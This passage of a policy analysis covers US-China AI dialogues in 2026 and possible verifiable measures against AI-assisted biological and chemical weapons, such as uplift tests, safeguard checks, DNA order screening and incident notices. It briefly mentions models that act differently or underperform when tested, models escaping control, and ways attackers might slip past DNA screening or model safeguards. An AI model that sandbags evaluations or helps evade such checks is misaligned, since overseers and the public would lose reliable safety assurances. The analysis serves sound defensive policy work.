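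The AI talks finally took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions them in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The ministry presumably meant the first within the trade negotiations, since officials had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier.

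*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Bessent said more about the American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. The change of officials also matters. Economic teams can meet often and have something to trade, but they have less reason to know about pathogens than the diplomats who work on the BWC. They may also be tempted to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

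Xi came closest to naming biological and chemical misuse at the White House on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry's English account, in which he said the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The Chinese original, carried by Yicai, is slightly stronger because its second term, *eyong* (恶用), means malicious use, though that still covers fraud as well as terrorism.

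Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the US Department of Justice. Prosecution can deter some crimes, but it comes too late to stop an engineered virus from spreading. In private, however, according to the Chinese account, he told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more. The White House had not published an account by the following morning.

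The written results followed within two days. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel as item seven. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced both as well, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the passage. The near-identical wording suggests that officials negotiated it, which makes this the firmest joint text on AI of the year.

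Two differences remain between the American and Chinese accounts. The White House said that both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The Americans also expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese "in" November.

A change from the earlier remarks matters more than either difference. Bessent had talked in May about non-state actors and Xi in September about malicious use, but the text that both governments accepted mentions only "risks and benefits". Officials may have wanted a broad phrase that left every subject open, but it commits neither government to discussing misuse, let alone biological misuse.

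The day before the summit, Amodei urged the UN Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Neither government included this more specific idea in its list.

The two governments also described the purpose of the new dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, the Chinese foreign ministry said on 28 September that it would continue the talks with Washington, but that the United Nations should play the central role. By then China also had its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Roytburg reports started in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Given Kratsios's statement, Washington is unlikely to let a bilateral text become a rule under the UN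 or the new organization.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

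The Americans gave more details over the following day. At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

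*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent giving two versions of this rule in one sentence. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". The first version covers a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since a soldier who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved but not in control.

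Xinhua's account of the meeting attributes to Xi the view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It does not present this as something the leaders agreed, and it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It uses the term "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's remarks, which suggests that China had not adopted the name. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

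China may well accept what Bessent described, since its white paper had called for human control of weapon systems a year earlier. But the United States would have no Chinese text to cite if the two governments later disagreed about it. The Lima understanding is firmer in this respect, though it covers far fewer weapons than the Shenzhen one.

### The dialogue round due in November

There appears to be no public record that the promised November exchange took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would happen and who would attend, a foreign ministry spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, described the talks as still to come. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance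 the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the exchange. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

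The Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, which cited a person involved in the negotiations. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces its post, which names three subjects:

- **Grading risks.** The two countries would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country failed to report.
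- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

Both agendas cover incidents. Bessent spoke of prompt warnings, while Yuyuan Tantian also asked for deadlines and consequences, which the Americans had not publicly offered. Neither agenda mentions biological or chemical weapons, though Bessent's exchange on testing could easily include biological tests.

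Whether the incident channel would help with misuse depends on how the governments define an incident, and they have not published a definition. Yuyuan Tantian's examples are models that escape or get out of control. If an American company found a user in China asking its model for help with a toxin, the model would be working normally and the company could close the account. Officials who thought only of runaway systems might therefore never send an alert, even though a quick warning could help the police find the user before an attack.

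EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A message about a suspected poisoner would need to reach police and health officials as well as the trade teams that arranged the channel.

### The nuclear understanding as a precedent

Supporters of an agreement on misuse often begin with the Lima sentence. It shows that the two governments could accept the same written limit on AI while they were in a dispute over chips, without first settling that dispute or trusting each other generally.

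But the sentence was unusually easy to accept. It is short and leaves "human control" undefined, so a president who had three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably still comply. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither was known to want a machine to make the decision, and any leader has strong reasons to keep that power. It also included no way to check compliance. Neither country let the other examine its command systems, and neither is likely to.

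A rule on biological misuse would differ first in that leaders could not keep it without the help of private companies. Officials would have to turn it into instructions for those companies, some of which would lose time or sales.

Such a rule would also succeed or fail by degrees. If, to use invented numbers, people made 10,000 dangerous requests to a country's models in a year and safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, ten would still get through. The other country could not fairly call this a broken promise, but it could not ignore those ten requests. No government could promise that nobody would ever get help, so negotiators would have to specify what governments and developers must do. They would also have to revise the rule as models improved, whereas the Lima sentence can stay as it is for decades.

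Checking compliance is the only thing that could be easier with the biological rule than with the nuclear one. A foreign laboratory can test a publicly available model, and retest it after every update, but no one can test a rival's nuclear command system. The Lima sentence worked without verification because each leader wanted to comply anyway, so it gives little guidance on a rule that some companies would rather avoid.

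The Chinese list that announced the AI dialogue also includes a more modest precedent, police cooperation on drugs. People's Daily reports that Chinese and American police had recently worked together on several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. This cooperation is closer to a rule on chemical misuse than the nuclear understanding is, because it targets private criminals, it involves substances that also have lawful uses, and each government can see whether the other has acted.

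However, the police had shipments and suspects to pursue, and drugs were already killing people. Officials working on AI and biological weapons would have to agree on a rule before they had a comparable case.

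## What an agreement could restrict and how compliance could be checked

Almost every country already belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, so governments could build on these treaties when writing a rule on AI-assisted weapons. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, so negotiators could add a rule on AI and chemical weapons to its existing system of checks, but they would have to create new checks for a rule on biological weapons.

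### Why only the chemical treaty has inspectors

CWC members must declare any chemical weapons they hold, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit these sites, check them against the declarations and watch members destroy their weapons. A member that suspects another can demand an inspection at short notice, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

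Inspectors can do this partly because chemical weapons are bulky. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, made from tonnes of ingredients. A biological stockpile, however, can be grown from a single vial in equipment that any vaccine maker owns. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that an observer cannot immediately tell a secret weapons programme from medical research, and that some specialists now think true verification of the BWC may be impossible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that earlier efforts at control even considered restricting breweries.

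Evidence gathered from a distance can mislead. Lewis gives the example of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but American officials said at the time that the soil contained an ingredient of a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

Both treaties ban things according to their purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the "general purpose criterion", under which everything relevant to the BWC is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a suitable type and quantity. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The criterion is harder to apply to an AI model, because the developer may have a lawful purpose while one user in a million does not. A rule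 on AI would have to limit the help that models give, whatever their developers intended.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

In the 1990s BWC members began negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits to relevant sites and investigations of suspected violations. Its supporters wanted to make any government less confident that it could hide a secret laboratory, though they did not expect inspectors to find every one. By July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported the chairman's text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*.

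On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the proposed Biological Weapons Protocol, even with changes. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that inspectors had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at suspicious sites abroad. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports that he also feared the protocol would expose American biodefence work and company secrets, and weaken the arrangements through which countries control sensitive exports.

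These objections are compatible, because an inspection could expose an honest company's valuable process and still miss violations at a dishonest company that has removed the evidence. Inspections of AI developers would have the same problem, since training data are valuable and easy to hide.

*Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that China joined a statement by non-aligned countries but at first made no public comment of its own. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now says that it regretted the talks' failure. The talks might have failed anyway, because some other countries were still insisting on their own demands.

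### The BWC talks in 2026

BWC members took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the new group to focus on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises peaceful cooperation.

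In August the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. Success was less close than that figure suggests, because any country could still reject the whole package and the hardest passages had not been settled. CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority supported the general direction.

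The final session opened on 7 December with a video message from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he warned that the treaty has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science.

Even if the session succeeds, it will lead to more talks about verification rather than to inspections. The proposed scientific advisory body could be useful sooner. Under the February draft, it could convene temporary expert groups at 60 days' notice, or faster if the experts agreed. That is quick enough to keep up with developments in AI.

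China and the United States have also disagreed in these talks about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct that began at a Chinese university. The United States supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 it rejected a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines, according to Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference. China replied that it had already softened "endorse" to "acknowledge" and could concede no more. The American government had changed since 2022, while the guidelines were still the same.

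China and the United States each support verification most readily when the burden falls on another country. At the CWC's 2025 conference, China asked the OPCW to increase its monitoring of the chemical weapons that Japan left behind, and it pressed Japan again a year later (CGTN, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026). The United States has reportedly limited its funding for two leading international agencies that verify weapons treaties (Stricker, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, 2026).

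### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Fluegel writes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Concordia AI saw possible common ground between it and the views of Xiao Xi, the Chinese scholar who has criticised the treaty's lack of binding verification.

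The details never followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that the United States submitted no working paper to the BWC meetings that December. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, did speak at a lunchtime event in Geneva, where he said AI could help countries fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

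AI could compare declarations with scientific papers and purchasing records faster than a small staff can, but it cannot check the contents of a freezer that nobody has photographed or recorded. A government accused on the basis of an American system's findings would also ask who had trained the system, and Chinese regulators already complain of false foreign test reports. Several countries could reduce this problem by running their own systems on the same public data and comparing the results, though human inspectors would still have to settle the serious cases.

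### The possible measures

An agreement on AI could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating models, data and DNA suppliers instead of searching for hidden weapons. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) treats general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate parts of prevention. The table adds a common definition and a duty to warn.

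| Measure | What it restricts | Who acts | How a breach would show | What checks might expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of dangerous uplift | Nothing directly; sets the line for other rules | Government testers and scientists | Two countries rate the same model very differently | Which steps hold attackers back |
| Tests before release | Release of untested or failing models | Developers and national testers | A model appears without a result, or fails a foreign retest | Unreleased models and test questions |
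| Safeguards on general models | Dangerous help to the public | Companies that run the models | Foreign testers obtain such help | How filters work |
| Controls on biological data and models | Access to the riskiest datasets and tools | Databases, universities and developers | Open publication is visible; private training is not | Drug research and training data |
| Gene synthesis screening | Sale of dangerous DNA to unsuitable customers | Companies that make DNA or the machines that produce it | A company fills a disguised test order | Customers' designs and lists of dangerous sequences |
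| Incident notices | Nothing; creates a duty to warn | Developers, police and official contacts | A country later discovers a case that the other knew about | Users' identities and detection methods |

### A shared definition of dangerous uplift

The Beijing scientists' red line forbids AI that "substantially" increases someone's ability to design weapons. Governments would have to define "substantially" in measurable terms. For example, they might classify a model as dangerous if untrained people using it complete an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks at least 10 percentage points more often than similar people using only the internet.

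They would also need to agree on how certain the result must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the internet group and 25% of the AI group succeed, a measured uplift of 15 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 0 to 30 points for the true uplift. With 200 people in each group, the range narrows to about 8 to 22, which still includes values below the limit. A government that wanted to release the model could argue that the result doesn't prove the model exceeds the limit, even if a more cautious government saw it as a warning. The definition would have to settle in advance how to classify a model when the range includes values on both sides of the limit.

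Negotiators should define what an agreement restricts without referring to intent. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that in 2015 China and the United States promised not to support the cyber theft of business secrets carried out with "the intent" of helping their companies. The promise did not last long, because neither country trusted the other to judge intent. Testers can measure what a model helps people do without judging what its developer intended.

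Lewis also writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Either country could use the same tactic when negotiating a limit based on computing power. A limit based on measured uplift would apply the same standard to a small Chinese model and a large American one.

A general definition exposes little. But if the negotiators listed the exact laboratory steps at which most attackers fail, attackers would learn where to seek help. The negotiators could publish the overall limit and leave the list of steps to a small group of vetted specialists.

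### Tests before release and safeguards afterwards

Under the simplest rule, each country would test its own developers' models before release and publish a short summary of the results. The other country could repeat the tests once the models were available. Neither government would have to give unreleased models to a rival.

Neither country has a firm legal basis for such a rule. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes the American review of models before release as strict but nominally "voluntary". China's regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, but Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has argued that the State Council needs explicit legal power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. According to Concordia AI, he also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive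 AI law. An agreement might therefore have to begin with a promise to pass domestic rules.

Testing each model only once would not be enough. Singer (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026) points out that models, unlike cars, change after they go on sale, because developers update them and users find new abilities. INHR also recommends that testers examine a model together with the robots and software it can operate. A chatbot that seems harmless alone might do much more when it controls a biological design tool.

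Foreign testers also could not test a model that a company used only internally. A rule about release would not cover such models, and checking them would require the kind of access that governments are least willing to give.

Safeguards are easier to check, because a foreign tester can simply use the public service. Suppose an agreement requires companies to stop at least 99% of an agreed class of dangerous requests. If testers send 300 such requests and none succeeds, they can be fairly confident that the company complies. A service that failed exactly 1% of the time would pass by luck only about 5% of the time:

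0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The calculation assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek showed how much worse safeguards perform when someone adapts their requests to the model's responses, so the testers would have to change their methods regularly. A company would also need to know that testing was under way, so that it did not mistake foreign officials for terrorists and report them. These checks apply only to models that a company runs itself.

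### Biological data and biological AI models

Governments could enact the London scientists' proposal to limit the most dangerous biological data and tools to verified researchers. INHR suggests assessing biosecurity risks both before developers build a biological AI model and before they release it. The early assessment costs less because nobody has yet paid for the training.

Foreign governments could easily detect the publication of a restricted model or dataset, but they would struggle to detect a laboratory training a private model on restricted data. An inspector could ask for the training records, but those might reveal a company's drug research, and the laboratory could provide false ones. Mahley's two objections from 2001 apply here almost as strongly as they did then.

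The two governments could still agree to control what their institutions publish without restricting private training. This would make it harder for a sect or lone attacker to obtain dangerous tools. It would do little to constrain a state programme, which could produce its own data.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

An attacker with a dangerous design still has to turn it into physical material. Companies that screen synthetic DNA orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether the order fits the customer's work. A vaccine laboratory is more likely to have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus than a new customer with a private address is.

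Screening DNA orders has known weaknesses. A buyer can split an order among several companies so that none sees the whole design. AI tools may also suggest a sequence that works like a listed toxin but looks different from it. Laboratories can buy desktop machines that make DNA, so rules that cover only mail-order companies miss part of the supply.

American and Chinese rules take different approaches to the problem. A 2024 American framework required scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screened orders and customers. It did not cover purchases made without federal funds. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to seek verifiable screening.

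China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, focuses on purchases of items on an official control list. Buyers must register the important equipment and special biological agents on that list, and individuals may not buy or own them. These rules help officials trace listed materials, but they do not require every DNA company to examine every sequence. NTI and its Chinese partner called for both countries to "pursue" mandatory screening of orders and customers, which would go beyond either country's approach.

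Each government could check the other's companies with disguised orders. A neutral organisation might order harmless DNA fragments that a good screening system should recognise, then report how many companies stopped the orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss body that works on DNA screening and endorsed INHR's recommendations, could do this. Both governments would have to authorise the orders in advance without warning the companies.

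The checks would expose few secrets, because the testers would use their own orders and would not see customers' orders. Access to the full list of dangerous sequences is more sensitive, because an attacker could use the list to find out which orders would pass screening. Countries could keep separate lists and compare how their companies respond to the same test orders.

DNA screening may also suit both governments' diplomatic positions. The Trench reports that DiNanno linked screening to the Biological Weapons Convention's two articles on national laws and peaceful cooperation. A common standard under the treaty would fit China's preference for bodies open to every country.

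### How to share a test that is itself sensitive

A test of weapons knowledge must ask about things that would help an attacker. Anyone who obtains the test therefore learns which problems matter and, from the answer key, how to solve them. A developer with access to the questions and answers could also train a model to look safe on that particular test.

Publishing a weaker test avoids the danger, but officials learn less from it, and giving a rival the real test requires a great deal of trust. Experts in both countries have therefore looked for ways to share the work around a test without sharing its contents.

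Singer would keep sensitive prompts and biological knowledge out of the talks, but thinks American and Chinese specialists could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. He wants officials to consult AI developers about what the talks should cover and what they should leave out, while remembering that these companies have their own interests.

Matt Sheehan proposes exchanges on building secure test environments and on examining models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he was mainly concerned with loss of control. The same work would help people who test models for biological risks, because they also need to know whether a model performs below its true ability in tests, and it reveals nothing about pathogens.

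The two countries could go further by testing the same models separately and comparing only the results. In an informal example that Singer mentions, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks were similar to his company's. Each organisation had used its own tests.

Such a comparison has to account for agreement by chance. Suppose each country tests the same ten open-weight models and calls three dangerous. If two of the three are the same, the countries agree on eight of the ten models, but testers who each chose three at random would agree on 5.8 on average. The two countries would need to compare more models, and discuss the ones on which they differed, before relying on each other's results.

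Each side could also guard against tampering by publishing a digital fingerprint of its questions before a test. This is a short code that does not reveal the text but would change if anyone altered a word. If a developer later complained that the testers had changed the questions to embarrass it, an agreed expert could check the originals against the code. This would address one kind of complaint about false test reports, though it would not show that the questions were fair.

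The World Internet Conference's experts instead proposed shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, with a central role for the UN. Shared tools would make results easier to compare, but a shared platform for biology would put the most sensitive questions in one place, where a single leak could expose them all. It would be safer to use the platform for harmless substitute tasks and keep the real questions within each country.

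### An incident notice, step by step

Suppose a violent sect in the United States is using an online model run by a Chinese company. The company's monitoring system notices several accounts whose questions, taken together, suggest an attempt to make a toxin. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 could carry a warning, if they had agreed on steps like these:

1. **The company checks the alert.** Trained reviewers read the conversations, stop the model from giving further help, preserve the records and inform a designated Chinese office.
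2. **The Chinese office sends a notice.** It tells its American counterpart which product was involved, when the activity took place, whether the danger is chemical or biological, how far the group seems to have got, and how confident the reviewers are. It includes enough account information for police to find the users.
3. **The American office alerts the police and health officials.** It confirms receipt within an agreed number of hours and asks for more evidence if investigators need it.
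4. **Both sides follow up.** The Americans say whether the threat was real. If the model gave dangerous help, the company repairs the safeguard and tells the Chinese office when it has done so.

The Chinese office would withhold the full conversations, details of the monitoring system, information about other users and any intelligence sources. Investigators might need to read some conversations to judge the danger. A few vetted specialists could see them under a separate procedure, so that the most harmful text did not circulate among trade officials and diplomats.

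Human review in the first step is essential because real cases are rare. A service with 10 million users might have ten who are trying to make a weapon. A monitoring system that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged person in a hundred would be dangerous. If the company forwarded every alert, the Americans would soon stop reading them, and hundreds of students and scientists might come under suspicion.

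The warning could also fail for political reasons. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A year earlier, China had suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The governments would need to agree to keep sending incident notices during disputes, and it would help to name a second contact in the police.

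An American company that discovered a user in China might hesitate to report them for a different reason. A mistaken report could lead to the arrest of an innocent researcher or political activist. The company would probably want stronger evidence before sending a name, and the delay could matter in a real emergency. It could instead describe only what the person had tried to do and promise to identify them once it received a legal request, which would be slower but easier to defend.

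If the sect had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model, the company would not have seen how the sect used it. American police might find the model on a seized computer, and the United States would then notify China. Chinese testers could then check whether newer models gave the same help.

The two governments could begin with limited information and incidents that are already public. Kyle Chan proposed this kind of "selective sharing" at a Brookings event in October 2026, according to China Daily. Officials could also rehearse an invented case like this one to test whether anyone answers the phone and whether the message reaches the police.

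### Which measures need the least trust

How much trust a measure needs depends on what a country would lose if the other cheated, and on how soon it would find out. On that basis, the six measures run from least to most demanding:

1. **Gene synthesis screening.** It makes attacks harder even if only one country does it, and test orders can reveal a careless supplier.
2. **A shared definition of uplift.** Neither country gives up a model or a secret by agreeing on how to measure danger in general terms. The risk is that one of them uses the talks to delay stricter rules.
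3. **Safeguards on models that companies run.** A company that complies alone may lose some customers, but foreign testers can check its competitors at any time.
4. **Incident notices.** The sender must trust the recipient with sensitive information, and neither side can easily tell when the other stays silent. Notices about public incidents would belong nearer the top.
5. **Tests before release.** Delays can cost a developer its lead, and foreign testers cannot examine a closed model before release without access that its maker will resist giving.
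6. **Controls on biological data and models.** Outsiders can see what a laboratory publishes but not what it trains in private, and a close inspection could expose valuable research. Controls on publication alone would need much less trust.

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks, scoring each from 1 to 5 for its value and for the chance of progress. The topics with the highest combined scores were weapons threats from AI models, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Because the ranking combines value with the chance of progress, a topic that ranked low could still be important. The seven former American officials were much less hopeful than the six participants in unofficial talks. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software. The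 sample was small, came largely from Kimmel's own contacts and included no serving Chinese officials, so the results reflect American experience more than what Beijing would accept.

Lewis is even more doubtful. He thinks an agreement needs a small number of participants who share a sense of danger and a belief that governments must act on it. He sees little sign that China is willing to have a serious discussion. At the Brookings event, he rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data, and suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. The three least demanding measures could all begin in that form. DNA companies, testers and AI developers could start collecting the missing data under common standards before either government had to decide whether to make the standards binding.
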